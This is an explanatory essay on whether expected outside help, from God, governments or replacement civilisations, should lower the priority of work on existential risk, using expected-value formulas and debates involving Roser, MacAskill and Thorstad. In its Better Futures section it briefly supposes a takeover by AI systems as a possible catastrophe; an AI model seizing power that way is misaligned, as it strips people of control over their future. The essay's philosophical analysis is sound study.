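# Whether Partial Outside Safeguards Should Lower the Priority of Existential-Risk Work

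## The question and the arithmetic behind it

An existential risk is a risk of human extinction, or of the permanent and drastic loss of humanity's potential. Proposed sources include nuclear war, engineered pandemics, asteroid impacts and a loss of control over advanced AI. Some people work deliberately to reduce these risks, and they ask others to give money or careers to the same end. Many people also expect help from God, from governments and companies, or from another civilisation that would take humanity's place. If they are right, or partly right, the deliberate work may matter less. Whether it does, and by how much, depends on simple arithmetic and a few disputed assumptions.

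Suppose a donor has $100,000. She could give it to global health. The charity evaluator GiveWell (2024) typically estimated that its top-charity grants saved a life for every $3,000 to $5,500, so her money would save roughly 18 to 33 people. Or she could fund a group that tries to prevent an engineered pandemic from killing everyone. She thinks there is an even chance that something other than this group's work would prevent that catastrophe. Perhaps governments would tighten control of the dangerous research in time, or God would not let it happen. Should that belief push her towards global health?

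The group's work is direct work, meaning effort that people undertake to reduce an existential risk. An outside safeguard is anything other than the direct work under consideration that may prevent, limit or make up for a catastrophe. The same programme can therefore be either, depending on whose decision is being considered. A government's biosecurity programme is an outside safeguard for the donor but direct work for the minister deciding whether to expand it.

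### How people compare priorities

The donor needs to know how much good her $100,000 would add, which is different from how bad the problem is. Economists call this marginal value, the expected good done by one further unit of effort or money. Effective altruists, who try to find the most effective ways of doing good, usually estimate it by combining scale, tractability and neglectedness. Holden Karnofsky developed this framework around 2013 and Owen Cotton-Barratt gave it a quantitative form in late 2014, according to the EA Forum's *ITN framework*. The careers organisation 80,000 Hours explains that form in *A framework for comparing global problems in terms of expected impact*. Scale is the good that would come from solving the whole problem. Tractability, which 80,000 Hours calls solvability, is the fraction of the problem that doubling the effort would solve. Neglectedness depends on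 how little effort the problem gets now, since a given sum is a larger proportional increase where others spend less.

Suppose the world spends $10 million a year on preventing the pandemic, and that doubling this would solve 1% of the problem. The donor's $100,000 is a 1% increase, so it solves about 0.01% of the problem. If the whole problem is a one-in-ten chance of extinction, her donation lowers the chance of extinction by about one in 100,000.

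That figure still leaves out what would have happened without her. Counterfactual impact is the difference between what happens with an action and what would have happened without it, and global-health funders routinely estimate it. In 2026 GiveWell described its largest grant so far, $276 million for malaria nets in the Democratic Republic of the Congo. It expected the grant to lead to the distribution of about 92 million nets, but thought 46 million of them would have reached people anyway, so the grant's counterfactual impact, counted in nets, is half its gross output. A donor who makes this deduction for malaria nets should be willing to make it for pandemic prevention too. Her deduction would also be half, because there is an even chance of outside rescue.

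80,000 Hours make a similar adjustment. They ask whether markets, governments or other altruists would solve a problem unaided, and how likely someone else is to step in. They also separate direct effort from indirect effort, which comes from people pursuing other aims. In their example, few institutes try to prevent the causes of ageing, but general biomedical research probably accounts for most of the progress. They usually count only direct effort when they score neglectedness, and account for indirect effort under solvability, because extra direct effort achieves less where others have already tried the promising approaches. These steps can be done in any order, but the adjustment should be made only once. Someone who marks a problem down because governments will probably solve it, and then again because governments already spend heavily on it, may have counted the same help twice.

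### Three kinds of outside safeguard

Some safeguards would prevent the present catastrophe or stop it before it reached everyone. People who expect this sort of help usually expect it from God, governments, companies, or other people working on the problem. Both the religious and the secular version appear in the comments under *Existential risk as common cause*, a 2018 post arguing that people with very different values should all want to reduce these risks. A Christian commenter suggested that because God acts in addition to human agency, a Christian's concern should be "somewhat mitigated relative to the atheist's concern". Another commenter described an objection common outside effective altruism as trusting "other people to handle that sort of thing".

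A later-period safeguard does not reduce the present danger, but it lowers later risk, which is the risk of catastrophe in each period after the one in which the direct work takes effect. Such safeguards are expected to come mostly from technologies and institutions that do not exist yet. *Defence in Depth Against Human Extinction* (Cotton-Barratt, Daniel and Sandberg, 2020) mentions settlements on other planets as a possible future protection against dangers that reach everywhere on Earth. A commenter on *Mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk*, a series of blog posts by the philosopher David Thorstad, expected advances in AI to bring either extinction or a massive drop in extinction risk.

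A replacement makes up for some of what a catastrophe destroyed. Possible replacements are civilisations elsewhere in the universe and intelligent species that might evolve on Earth after humans. *Extinction of the human species* (ÓhÉigeartaigh, 2025) takes the common academic definition of existential risk from the philosopher Nick Bostrom. That definition refers to the premature extinction of "Earth-originating intelligent life". Read strictly, it might not count human extinction as an existential catastrophe if another intelligent species later evolved here. Defining existential risk in terms of humanity separates the loss from the possible compensation, making it possible to ask how much the compensation is worth.

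The donor's even chance is a belief about a blocking safeguard, and the formula below is about blocking.

### The formula

Let p be the probability of the catastrophe if no outside help comes. Let s be the safeguard strength: the probability that an outside safeguard averts a catastrophe that would otherwise happen, from 0 (no help) to 1 (a guarantee). The catastrophe then occurs only if it gets under way and the safeguard fails, so the remaining risk is

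p(1 − s).

Now suppose direct work cuts p by a fraction f, to (1 − f)p. The remaining risk becomes (1 − f)p(1 − s), and the difference between the two, which is the risk that the direct work removes, is

fp(1 − s).

With p = 10% and f = 10%, the results are as follows.

| Safeguard strength (s) | Risk without direct work | Risk with direct work | Risk removed, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
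| 0 | 10% | 9% | 1 |
| 0.5 | 5% | 4.5% | 0.5 |
| 0.9 | 1% | 0.9% | 0.1 |
| 1 | 0% | 0% | 0 |

The benefit is proportional to the chance that the safeguard fails, so it reaches zero only at s = 1. A 90% chance of rescue still leaves a tenth of the original benefit. At s = 0.5, the donor's reduction in risk falls from one in 100,000 to one in 200,000. Whether that is still better than saving 18 to 33 lives depends on how much she thinks is at stake.

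The work can look equally effective in every row but the last if its effect is measured as a relative reduction in risk. Thorstad (2023), in *Three mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk*, points out that a "20% reduction" may mean a fall from 10% to 8% (relative) or from 30% to 10% (absolute). In the table, the relative reduction is always a tenth, however strong the safeguard, as long as some risk remains. The absolute reduction falls as the safeguard gets stronger, and expected lives and expected future value depend on the absolute reduction.

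Cotton-Barratt and his co-authors reach nearly the same structure by treating extinction as the failure of three layers of defence: prevention, response, and the resilience that lets some people survive and rebuild. Their formula is p = c·g·e, where c is the probability that a danger gets past prevention, g the probability that it then gets past the response, and e the probability that it then overcomes resilience. Their p is therefore the final probability of extinction, after all three layers. An outside safeguard works like one more layer, which the danger gets past with probability 1 − s. They observe that lowering c by 0.1 lowers the probability of extinction by 0.1·g·e, so the same absolute improvement in one layer is worth more where the others are weak. They also note that halving any factor halves the product. Raising s from 0.9 to 0.95 halves 1 − s, so it does as much good as halving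 p, and someone with influence over the safeguard may do better to strengthen it than to work on p.

The 10% in the table is only a round number. Thorstad cites Toby Ord's estimate of about 17% for all existential risk this century and a median estimate of 19% from attendees at a 2008 conference on global catastrophic risks. Estimates for single causes vary widely. ÓhÉigeartaigh reports that Piers Millett and Andrew Snyder-Beattie considered extinction caused primarily by an engineered pathogen to be extremely unlikely, while Ord put its probability as high as one in 30 for the coming century.

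A published estimate cannot simply be used as p, because p is the risk without help and many estimates may already account for some help. One calculation in ÓhÉigeartaigh's review uses the survival record of the genus *Homo* to put the annual chance of extinction from natural causes below one in 870,000. If God, or anything else, has been protecting humanity from asteroids and eruptions, that record already reflects the protection, and multiplying the result by 1 − s would count it twice. The same problem arises when an expert gives a low estimate because they expect governments to react.

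### Where s comes from

Hardly anyone has a direct estimate of s, but people tend to have some doubt about whether a helper exists and some further doubt about whether it would succeed. To get s, we multiply the two probabilities. If someone gives a 40% chance that the helper exists, and a 50% chance that it would avert the catastrophe if it does, then s is 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.2. With p and f at 10% as before, the remaining risk is 8% and direct work removes 0.8 percentage points. The 50% has to assume that the helper exists, because otherwise the doubt about its existence would be counted twice. Further uncertain steps are multiplied in the same way. If the helper would be willing to act in only half of the cases where it exists, and would succeed in half of those, s falls to 0.1. Even modest doubt at each step makes it hard to stay confident of rescue, since three steps at 80% each give an s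 of only about 0.51.

The formula gives the same result whether s = 0.5 means that a helper works half the time or that there is a 50% chance a perfectly reliable helper exists. In the second case, direct work reduces the risk by nothing if the helper exists and by one percentage point if it does not, which averages to the 0.5 in the table. 80,000 Hours similarly scores a 10% chance of solving a whole problem the same as a guaranteed 10% reduction in it, though it concedes that a risk-averse person might value the two differently.

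### What has to be true for the formula to hold

One requirement is that s does not change when people do more direct work, but it might. Campaigners might alarm a government into acting, which would raise s, or officials might relax because a private group seems to have the matter in hand, which would lower it. Small changes in s matter a great deal. With p and f at 10% and s at 0.5, direct work lowers the remaining risk from 5% to 4.5%. If the same work also lowers s to 0.45, the remaining risk is 9% × 0.55, or 4.95%, and almost all the benefit is lost. If it raises s to 0.55 instead, the remaining risk is 4.05% and the benefit nearly doubles. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues acknowledge that their model leaves out interactions between layers. They give the example of traffic restrictions during a pandemic, which might slow research on a treatment but might also happen to hinder terrorists.

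The safeguard also has to be equally strong in all circumstances, which is harder to believe. Suppose half of the 10% comes from slow disasters, which governments would stop nine times in ten, and half from sudden ones, which they would stop one time in ten. The average s is 0.5, which implies that direct work taking one percentage point off either kind would remove 0.5 points of remaining risk. In fact, it would remove 0.9 points if aimed at sudden disasters and 0.1 if aimed at slow ones. Several safeguards may also fail in the same circumstances, which is known as correlated failure. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues describe the deadliest accident in aviation history, in which two planes collided on a runway. A terrorist attack elsewhere had diverted traffic to the airport, and the congestion had blocked the separate taxiing routes that normally kept planes apart. They suggest that regional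 wars could similarly weaken defences against extinction by damaging the international cooperation that many of them depend on.

Finally, the safeguard must operate only in the present period. Thorstad distinguishes period risk, the chance of catastrophe in a single period such as a century, from cumulative risk, the chance of at least one catastrophe over many periods. If the risk in each of N periods is r, the cumulative risk is 1 − (1 − r)^N, so a steady 10% a century gives about 65% over ten centuries. Direct work in this century mostly improves the odds of reaching the next one, and the value of reaching it depends on how dangerous later centuries will be. A safeguard in later periods can therefore make direct work today more valuable. This happens under the time of perils hypothesis, which holds that existential risk is high now but will soon fall to a very low level and stay there.

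## The view that expected help should lower the priority

Suppose a Christian and an atheist agree about the danger from engineered pandemics, what governments will do about it, and how much a donation would achieve. They disagree only about God. If the Christian thinks there is a 20% chance that God would avert a catastrophe that nobody else would have stopped, then by the formula p(1 − s) direct work is worth 80% as much to her as to the atheist. The discount applies even if she thinks rescue is unlikely.

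Dominic Roser made this argument, without the numbers, in a comment under *Existential risk as common cause*. The arithmetic is hard to fault, but people can dispute the size of the discount and whether it is ever large enough to change what anyone should do.

### Roser's exchange with technicalities

The post, written under the name technicalities, begins with someone who thinks that only art makes life worth living. Even this person has a reason to prevent extinction, because it would end all art, and the same reasoning works for almost anything else that people value for its own sake. But preventing extinction is the most important thing to do, rather than just a good thing to do, only if extinction is fairly likely fairly soon and people can do something about it. The author was 70% confident in the argument.

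The post also lists people who can ignore it, including egoists, people who put duties to their own circle above duties to any number of strangers, people who think life is bad on balance, and people who think morality is about honouring values in their own conduct rather than promoting them in the world. People who are "well above 99%" confident that no action can affect extinction are also exempt. An earlier version exempted people who were that confident extinction would not happen, but the post dropped this exemption because of Toby Ord's argument that a low risk implies a longer and more valuable future. Someone who gives rescue a 50% chance is not exempt.

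On 30 April 2019 Roser, posting as dominicroser, linked in the thread to a blog post he had written that month on whether Christians should share effective altruists' emphasis on the long term. In May the user technicalities replied with a five-point summary. According to the summary, Roser held that Christians can trust God to make things right, which limits how much they should worry about the long term but not how much they should plan for it. He also held that God is better than humans at looking after the distant future and has promised not to destroy the world by flood again. In his view, as summarized, Christians have no duty to bring as many people as possible into existence, and they need only lift others out of subsistence, leaving any greater happiness to God.

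Only the claims about God's care and the flood concern rescue, and so bear on s. Someone who accepts the claims about population and happiness has narrower duties to the future even if s is zero, because she thinks a large and happy future population is not her responsibility.

The commenter technicalities thought the points about God's action depended on miracles. They preferred a theology in which the whole causal history of the universe is God's agency, which would leave Christians as responsible for preventing extinction as anyone else. Roser replied in February 2020 that he found it hard to leave miracles out of classical theism but did not think his argument needed them. He argued that even a God who works within the causal history of the universe surely acts in addition to human agency, sometimes surprisingly, so a Christian's concern should to that extent be "somewhat mitigated" compared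 with an atheist's.

This disagreement depends on what would happen if the direct work stopped. If God acts only through the people who do that work, the help stops when they do, and it adds nothing to s. But God might also act without a miracle through other means, such as an official who bans a dangerous experiment or a mutation that makes a virus milder, and then s is above zero.

Roser did not say how much "somewhat" is. He accepted technicalities' complaint that his blog post gave no clear advice and called the post only a start. He also said that the far future should get more consideration than it typically does. As a way forward, technicalities had suggested the parliamentary model of ethics, in which a person gives each view she finds plausible a share of the votes that matches her confidence in it. For an expected-value version, imagine a Christian who gives 20% credence to fatalism,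 on which her efforts change nothing, 30% to a God who would avert half of all otherwise unstoppable catastrophes, and 50% to a God who leaves such matters to people. Direct work keeps none of its value on the first view, half on the second and all on the third, for a weighted average of 65%. Fatalism, which involves no expectation of rescue, accounts for more than half of her discount.

Roser's *Control or surrender* is one example of the theology that might justify such credences. It contrasts effective altruism, which encourages people to take control of how they do good, with Christianity, which encourages surrender. Many of the other comments under the 2018 post were about values, such as whether preventing suffering gives people a reason to welcome extinction. One comment described a secular counterpart to Roser's view, the objection that extinction is less than 1% likely because other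 people will handle it. That estimate already includes the expected help, so the discount does not apply again.

### When a discount changes a ranking

A correct discount may not change where a donor gives if she gives everything to the best cause she can find. Suppose that, before accounting for outside help, an extra dollar does L times as much good in direct work as in the next-best cause. If expected help reduces the value of direct work by a fraction s, the ratio falls to L(1 − s). Direct work therefore stays ahead if and only if L is greater than 1/(1 − s).

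| Safeguard strength (s) | Lead that direct work needs in order to stay ahead |
|---|---|
| 0.2 | 1.25 times |
| 0.5 | 2 times |
| 0.8 | 5 times |
| 0.9 | 10 times |
| 0.99 | 100 times |

The view that expected help should lower the priority therefore matters most to people who think the causes are close in effectiveness. Someone who thinks direct work is 1.5 times as effective as the alternative should switch once s passes one third. Many effective altruists think the ratio is far higher. According to *Existential risk from a Thomist Christian perspective*, movement leaders surveyed in 2018 considered measures aimed at the far future 33 times as effective as measures aimed at reducing poverty. Someone who accepted that ratio should switch to poverty only once s passed about 0.97. If the leaders had already allowed for what governments would do, only help they had left out, such as God's,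 should count towards the 0.97.

The lead can be much smaller for people who count only benefits to those alive today, and commenters on *Existential risk as common cause* disagreed widely about its size. One compared $100,000 per life saved, a figure from a model by Gregory Lewis, with $3,500 for the Against Malaria Foundation, a charity that funds bed nets. On those numbers, direct work is behind even before any discount. Another commenter cited an estimate for AI safety of between $3 and $1,000 per life in the present generation. At $1,000, direct work leads by 3.5 to 1, and an s of 0.72 is enough to reverse the order. At $3, it would still be ahead with s at 0.999. These were rough guesses, and they are now old, but the highest is more than 30,000 times the lowest, while moving s from 0 to 0.9 changes the answer by a factor of ten. Anyone this uncertain about cost will usually learn more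 by improving the cost estimate than by refining their s.

The comparison must also account for help the other cause might receive. Other people might buy the bed nets if the donor does not, and a Christian who trusts God to protect humanity may also trust God to care for the poor. If t is the chance that the other cause's good would happen anyway, and the estimate of its value does not already allow for this, the lead becomes L(1 − s)/(1 − t). If s and t are equal, they cancel and the ranking does not change. So expecting help strengthens the case for global health only if the donor expects more help against extinction than against malaria. She may, since governments have strong reasons to stop a pandemic that would kill their own citizens and weaker reasons to pay for nets abroad. But she would need an argument for the difference beyond a general confidence that God or other people will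 provide.

The discount can matter well below the threshold for a large foundation, or for a community dividing its money among causes, because the returns to most causes fall as spending rises. Suppose returns are logarithmic, so that each doubling of a cause's budget does the same amount of good, and suppose direct work leads by 3 to 1 when both causes have equal budgets. The best division then gives direct work 75% of the money. With s at 0.5, the lead falls to 1.5 to 1 and the best share falls to 60%, which cuts direct work's budget by a fifth. I think this is the best form of the proportional view, since it does not depend on the causes being nearly tied.

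### Moving effort between risks

Expected help is rarely the same for every danger. A believer who relies on God's promise after the flood has a reason to stop worrying about floods, but the promise does not cover pandemics. Someone who trusts governments may trust them more to handle dangers that come with plenty of warning.

In the earlier example, governments would stop slow disasters nine times in ten and sudden ones one time in ten. If both kinds are equally easy to reduce, a donor who splits her money evenly between them should move it to sudden disasters before she considers leaving direct work.

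This also changes the discount she should use when comparing direct work with other causes. She can now fund the best work available to her, which has an s of 0.1, so direct work needs a lead of just over 1.1 times, rather than the 2 times suggested by the average s of 0.5 across the two risks. Someone who expects uneven help should therefore be more willing to switch to a different risk than to a different cause.

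### Better Futures

A recent secular argument also gives survival less priority because survival is already fairly likely. In *Introducing Better Futures*, the first in a series of essays for the research group Forethought, the philosopher William MacAskill (2025) divides the value of the future into two factors, Surviving and Flourishing. Surviving is the chance of getting through this century without a catastrophe that leaves the future almost worthless, such as extinction or a takeover by AI systems that produce nothing of value. Flourishing is the expected value of the future if humanity survives, as a percentage of the best feasible future. *Supplement* (MacAskill 2026), a more technical piece written with Phil Trammell, defines "best feasible" as the 99.99th centile of a person's probability distribution over how good the future could be. Multiplying Surviving by Flourishing gives the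 approximate expected value of the future.

MacAskill illustrates this with 80% for Surviving and 10% for Flourishing, which he says are close to his own views. Removing all risk of catastrophe would add 20 percentage points to the chance of a future worth 10% of the best, a gain of 2% of the best feasible value. Making the future as good as it could be, without changing the risk, would give an 80% chance of adding 90 percentage points of value, a gain of 72%. The second gain is 36 times as large as the first. Raising Flourishing from 10% to 12.5% would do as much good as removing all the risk.

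The arithmetic is right, but the ratio depends heavily on the inputs and on how one measures progress. In the supplement, it ranges from 1.9, with Surviving at 65% and Flourishing at 50%, to 9,801, with Surviving at 99% and Flourishing at 1%. (For the last case, the supplement's table gives the gains from solving each problem completely, although its heading refers to a 1% reduction. The ratio is the same either way.) These ratios compare equal proportional cuts in the two problems. If we instead compare a one-percentage-point increase in each figure, the ratio in MacAskill's main example falls from 36 to 8. On either measure, Flourishing is the larger problem whenever its figure is lower than Surviving's.

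MacAskill accepts that people who think catastrophe is very likely will not be persuaded. In the summary post *Should we aim for flourishing over mere survival?* he cites extinction estimates of about 4% from the forecasting site Metaculus and 1% from a survey of superforecasters, people with strong records in forecasting tournaments. But in *Existential Choices Symposium with Will MacAskill and other special guests*, a written debate hosted by Tremlett (2025), Greg Colbourn, who campaigns for a moratorium on advanced AI, put the risk this century at about 90% without one. That would put Surviving at 10%, and if Flourishing is also at 10%, the two problems are the same size.

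Outside safeguards affect this argument through the figure for Surviving. MacAskill's 20% risk is what remains after all the help he expects, so it corresponds to p(1 − s) rather than p. If the risk without help is 40%, for example, an s of 0.5 gives his 20%. If s rises to 0.75, the remaining risk falls to 10% and the ratio rises from 36 to 81. Better safeguards halve the gain from ending the risk, and they also make humanity more likely to survive to enjoy a better future. The second effect does not make bed nets more valuable, so expected help favours work on Flourishing somewhat more than it favours global health.

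MacAskill also expects more help to arrive. The US government values a statistical life at around $10 million when it estimates what citizens would pay to reduce their risk of death. He calculates that, at that price, Americans should be willing to pay over $1 trillion to avoid a 0.1-percentage-point chance of a catastrophe that would kill them all. He does not expect them to spend that much, but he thinks evidence of danger will move some of them to act, while very few people will ever campaign over the use of distant stars. At the symposium, Toby Tremlett answered that the $10 million figure is meant for choosing between much smaller investments and is little guide to what a government would pay to avoid extinction. A reader of the summary post doubted that people act on such preferences at all. The reader pointed out that ageing kills nearly everyone who does not die of something else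 first, yet ordinary people spend more time and money on their local sports team than on anti-ageing research.

The main reply to *Better Futures* is that improving the distant future may be too hard. Extinction is permanent, as the philosopher Andreas Mogensen pointed out at Tremlett's symposium, so preventing it has a lasting effect if later risks are low, whereas a change in values or institutions may fade over the centuries. Mogensen asked whether the case for Flourishing therefore depends on a near-term event that would lock values in. MacAskill said he thought lock-in this century was quite a bit more likely than extinction, either because advanced AI could enforce institutions indefinitely or because whoever settles a star system might be able to defend it against anyone. Mogensen's gut reaction was that extinction was at least as likely, though he had not thought about it much.

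It is also hard to know which changes would be improvements. Giving legal rights to digital minds might protect an enormous number of beings from harm, but a commenter on the summary post noted that it could also disempower humans, whom those beings would vastly outnumber. The commenter thought that preventing extinction, by comparison, often looks like one of the most robust things anyone can do. Similar doubts led some participants in *Discussion Thread* (2025), a forum debate held that March, to favour work against extinction.

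MacAskill calls tractability the strongest argument against his position. He and Trammell guess that work on Flourishing is 10 to 100 times less tractable than work on Surviving, but also 10 to 100 times more neglected, so the two roughly cancel. They also put the difference in scale at around 100 times, so Flourishing would be about 100 times ahead by their own numbers. They conclude only that it is "at least in the same ballpark", which seems wise because their guesses are so rough. They take some encouragement from the history of AI safety, which once struck them as nearly hopeless and now supports dozens of organisations.

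If the two kinds of work are close in value, modest extra help could reverse their order. A 1.2-to-1 lead for direct work disappears once s passes 0.17. But MacAskill's figures already include the help he expects from governments and the public, so only someone who expects more help than he does can apply this further discount.

### Help that fails where the danger is greatest

Correlated failure can make a discount based on the average s misleading even for a single risk. In an invented example, the world is equally likely to be safe or dangerous. In the safe world, the risk is 2% and outside safeguards work 90% of the time. In the dangerous world, the risk is 18% and they work 10% of the time. Direct work cuts the risk by a tenth in either world.

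| | Safe world | Dangerous world | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk without help | 2% | 18% | 10% |
| Safeguard strength (s) | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.5 |
| Risk removed by direct work, without help (percentage points) | 0.2 | 1.8 | 1 |
| Risk removed by direct work, with help (percentage points) | 0.02 | 1.62 | 0.82 |

Direct work keeps 82% of its value here, although the average s of 0.5 suggests it should lose half. Nine tenths of the danger is in the world where help is weak, so the strong safeguards in the safe world have little to protect against. The relevant average weights s by danger and is 0.18 here. Using it lowers the lead that direct work needs from 2 times to about 1.2 times.

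The correlation could also run the other way. If help were strong in the dangerous world and weak in the safe one, direct work would keep only 18% of its value, a far larger discount than the average implies. Someone who thinks that God intervenes when catastrophe is imminent, or that governments respond in proportion to the threat, should expect this pattern. MacAskill's latent demand is somewhat similar, since he expects people to pay more attention as the danger becomes clearer.

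Help from governments seems more likely to be weak in dangerous worlds because, as MacAskill himself argues, a world that needs saving is more likely to be uncoordinated and poorly run. A government that has let the risk reach 18% will probably not deal competently with the emergency. God's help need not depend on the quality of governments, so this argument weakens Roser's discount less than the discount of someone who trusts other people to handle the problem.

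But MacAskill and Trammell use the same observation to argue against work on survival. If dangerous worlds are badly run, the futures saved there may be poor. In the MacAskill supplement's example, a well-run world has a 2% risk of catastrophe and Flourishing of 19%, while a badly run world has a 38% risk and Flourishing of 1%. Each is equally likely, so average Flourishing is 10%. But if someone prevents a catastrophe, there is a 95% chance that she did so in the badly run world. On average, the future she saved is worth only 1.9% of the best feasible one, so her work is about five times less valuable than it looked from the 10% average.

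If both effects apply in the invented example, and the future is worth 19% of the best in the safe world and 1% in the dangerous one, direct work keeps only 10% of the value it would seem to have based on average risk and average Flourishing with no help. Without safeguards it would still keep only 28%, so help removes almost two thirds of what is left. That is more than the average s suggests, because much of the remaining value lies in the safe world, where the safeguards are strong. With a milder difference, 12% in the safe world and 8% in the dangerous one, direct work keeps 66% with safeguards included.

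MacAskill and Trammell also describe a case in which dangerous worlds have better futures. Nobody knows how much capability the best possible algorithms could get out of a given amount of computing power. If it is a lot, AI may reach dangerous levels faster, which raises the risk of a takeover, but a civilisation that survives can do more good with the same resources. They think this effect is probably weaker than the one from bad government, but call this debatable.

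## The view that the stakes outweigh any partial safeguard

Some philosophers think direct work on existential risk is so valuable that no partial safeguard could cancel its priority, because so many people could live in the future. The best-known calculation, in Bostrom's *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority* (2013), assumes that humanity never leaves Earth and keeps a population of one billion for another billion years. At 100 years per life, that makes 10^16 future lives. Bostrom considered this conservative because it leaves out space settlement and minds that run on computers. Lowering the risk of extinction by one millionth of one percentage point, or 10^−8, then saves 10^16 × 10^−8 = 10^8 lives in expectation.

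The stakes are so large that outside help makes little difference. If direct work reduces p by 10^−8 and safeguard strength is 0.9, the remaining risk falls by 10^−9, which is still worth 10^7 lives. Even this tenfold discount may be unnecessary, since the abstract of Bostrom's paper refers to reductions in "net existential risk". If the 10^−8 is the reduction that remains after everyone else has reacted, it already includes the discount.

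The donor in the earlier example lowered the chance of extinction by about one in 100,000 with her $100,000. With 10^16 lives at stake, that is worth 10^11 lives, against the 18 to 33 she could save through global health. Outside help would reverse the order only if its chance of failing were below about one in three billion. Less extreme estimates lead to a similar conclusion. Hilary Greaves and William MacAskill put the cost of early work to detect dangerous asteroids at 14 cents per expected life saved, as Thorstad reports. Saving a life through global health costs $3,000, about 21,000 times as much, so the asteroid work remains the better use of money until s passes 0.99995.

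People who hold this view therefore think that only near-certainty of rescue could change the ranking, and that nobody is justified in being that certain. A Christian who is 99.9% sure that God would prevent extinction still allows a one-in-a-thousand chance that he would not. For the donor, a thousandth of 10^11 lives is 100 million lives. If the 10^16 figure is right, she can be very confident of rescue and still have an overwhelming reason to fund direct work.

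### Thorstad's simple model

*High risk, low reward* (2023), also by Thorstad, challenges the step from a large possible future to a large benefit from reducing risk now. It starts with a simple model that Thorstad takes from Toby Ord. Each century that humanity survives is worth v, and each century carries the same risk of extinction, r. If humanity survives this century, it gets v for this century, has a 1 − r chance of getting v for the next one, a (1 − r)² chance for the one after that, and so on. Surviving this century is therefore worth

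v + (1 − r)v + (1 − r)²v + … = v/r.

With r at 20%, that is five centuries' worth of value. With r at 0.1%, it is a thousand.

Now suppose direct work cuts this century's risk by a fraction f and leaves later centuries as they were. The chance of surviving this century rises from 1 − r to 1 − (1 − f)r, which is an increase of fr. The work is worth

fr × v/r = fv.

Cutting this century's risk by a given fraction is worth the same whatever the risk level r. When r is high, there is more risk to remove, but the future that the work protects is also likely to be short. If v is the value of one century, halving the risk is worth v/2, whether it falls from 20% to 10% or from 2% to 1%. Even removing all of this century's risk is worth only v.

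On these assumptions, with a billion lives per century and a risk of 20%, surviving this century is worth five billion lives. Lowering the risk by 10^−8 then saves 50 lives in expectation, compared with Bostrom's 100 million.

Thorstad then relaxes the assumptions. If each century is better than the last, direct work is worth more, but not enough to support the argument while risk stays high. At 20% risk per century, a 10% cut in this century's risk is worth 0.5v if value grows linearly, 4.5v if it grows with the square of time and 60.5v if it grows with the cube. At 0.2% risk, the same cut is worth 50v, about 50,000v and about 75 million v in those three cases. Lasting reductions in risk add less value than one might expect. From a starting level of 20%, cutting the risk in every future century by 10% is worth only five ninths of v, and cutting it by 90% is worth 45v.

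If the danger is permanent, it reduces what there is to save, so it can count against direct work, even though people often stress how dangerous the world is to show that such work matters.

### The three alleged errors

In *Three mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk*, Thorstad applies this kind of reasoning to published estimates. He argues that they contain three mistakes: confusing cumulative risk with period risk, ignoring background risk, and neglecting how populations change.

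He uses Bostrom's calculation to illustrate the confusion about cumulative risk. For all 10^16 lives to have a 10^−8 chance of existing, humanity needs at least a 10^−8 chance of surviving for ten million centuries. If the risk is the same in each century, it must be below about two in a million. Ord's estimate of 17% for this century is almost 100,000 times higher. A change that sounds tiny over a billion years therefore requires an enormous fall in the risk per century, mostly in centuries that nobody alive now can control.

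Thorstad's example of ignoring background risk is a paper by Piers Millett and Andrew Snyder-Beattie on biosecurity. They considered a $250 billion programme that would cut the risk of biological catastrophe by 1%, and assumed that 10 billion people would otherwise live on Earth for a million years. On the highest of their three estimates of biological risk, the programme could cost as little as 12.5 cents per year of life saved. But people saved from a pathogen, or their descendants, might still die in a nuclear war. When Thorstad adds enough other dangers to bring the total risk to 20% per century, the cost on the highest estimate rises to between $50 and $200. On the other two estimates, it is at least $7,100. He uses about $100 as a benchmark for good global-health work. If the programme also lowers risk only in this century, the cost on the highest estimate rises further, to between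 $250 and $1,000.

The population error is assuming that people will fill whatever space is available. MacAskill has represented the future population as five million stick figures, each standing for 10 billion people. Thorstad contrasts this with projections by Mike Geruso and Dean Spears, who assume that fertility settles at 1.66 births per woman. In their projections, the population dwindles and only 20 to 30 billion more people are ever born, or two to three stick figures. Raising fertility to 1.8 barely changes the total.

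Space settlement would allow a much larger population, but its speed matters. Christian Tarsney modelled a civilisation that expands at a tenth of the speed of light. He compared spending money to slightly raise its chance of surviving the next thousand years with spending the same amount on global health. Raising the chance of survival was worth more as long as extinction risk stayed below about 1.34% per century. If each colony instead needs a thousand years to mature before its people move on, as Thorstad supposes, that threshold falls to about 0.145%.

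In a forum comment, the philosopher Richard Yetter Chappell objects to extending today's population trends so far, because he doubts that standard models apply after the invention of artificial wombs. Thorstad doubts that technology will reverse the decline in fertility, since it continued while washing machines, disposable nappies and fertility treatment made it easier to have and raise children. He also leaves digital minds out of his population estimates, though he acknowledges that people could program them to expand. This is a large omission, because many of the biggest estimates of the future population depend on digital minds.

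The criticisms about cumulative and background risk depend on later centuries remaining dangerous. If risk soon falls almost to zero, someone who survives this century's pathogens is unlikely to die in a later catastrophe. Raising the chance of surviving this century by 10^−8 would then also raise the chance of surviving for a billion years by almost as much. The population criticism would still apply, since even a very safe humanity could choose to have few children.

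### The time of perils

The usual reply is the time of perils hypothesis. The name comes from the astronomer Carl Sagan, who thought a species could reach safety by learning to control its destructive technologies and spreading to other planets. In *Doomsday rings twice*, Mogensen (2019) attributes similar views to the philosophers John Leslie, who expected about a century and a half of grave danger, and Derek Parfit, who thought humanity could get through its most dangerous period by acting wisely over the next few centuries.

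To put this in the model, suppose that the risk is r for N centuries, including this one, and then falls to q for good. A cut of f in this century's risk is now worth

fv[1 − (1 − r)^N] + fr(1 − r)^(N−1) × v(1 − q)/q.

The part before the plus sign is the gain during the dangerous centuries, which is at most fv. The rest is the gain from reaching safety, which is the extra chance of surviving this century (fr) times the chance of surviving the other dangerous centuries times the value of a safe future (roughly v/q). The results below use r = 20% and f = 10%.

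| Later risk per century (q) | 2 dangerous centuries | 10 dangerous centuries | 50 dangerous centuries |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1.6v | 0.4v | 0.1v |
| 0.1% | 16v | 2.8v | 0.1v |
| 0.01% | 160v | 26.9v | 0.1v |

(One sentence in *High risk, low reward* gives 160 for a later risk of 0.1%, but the paper's formula and table give 16.) The value is large only if the danger ends soon and the later risk is very low. If that risk were one in 100 million and the danger lasted two centuries, the cut would be worth about 1.6 million centuries, which would roughly restore Bostrom's conclusion.

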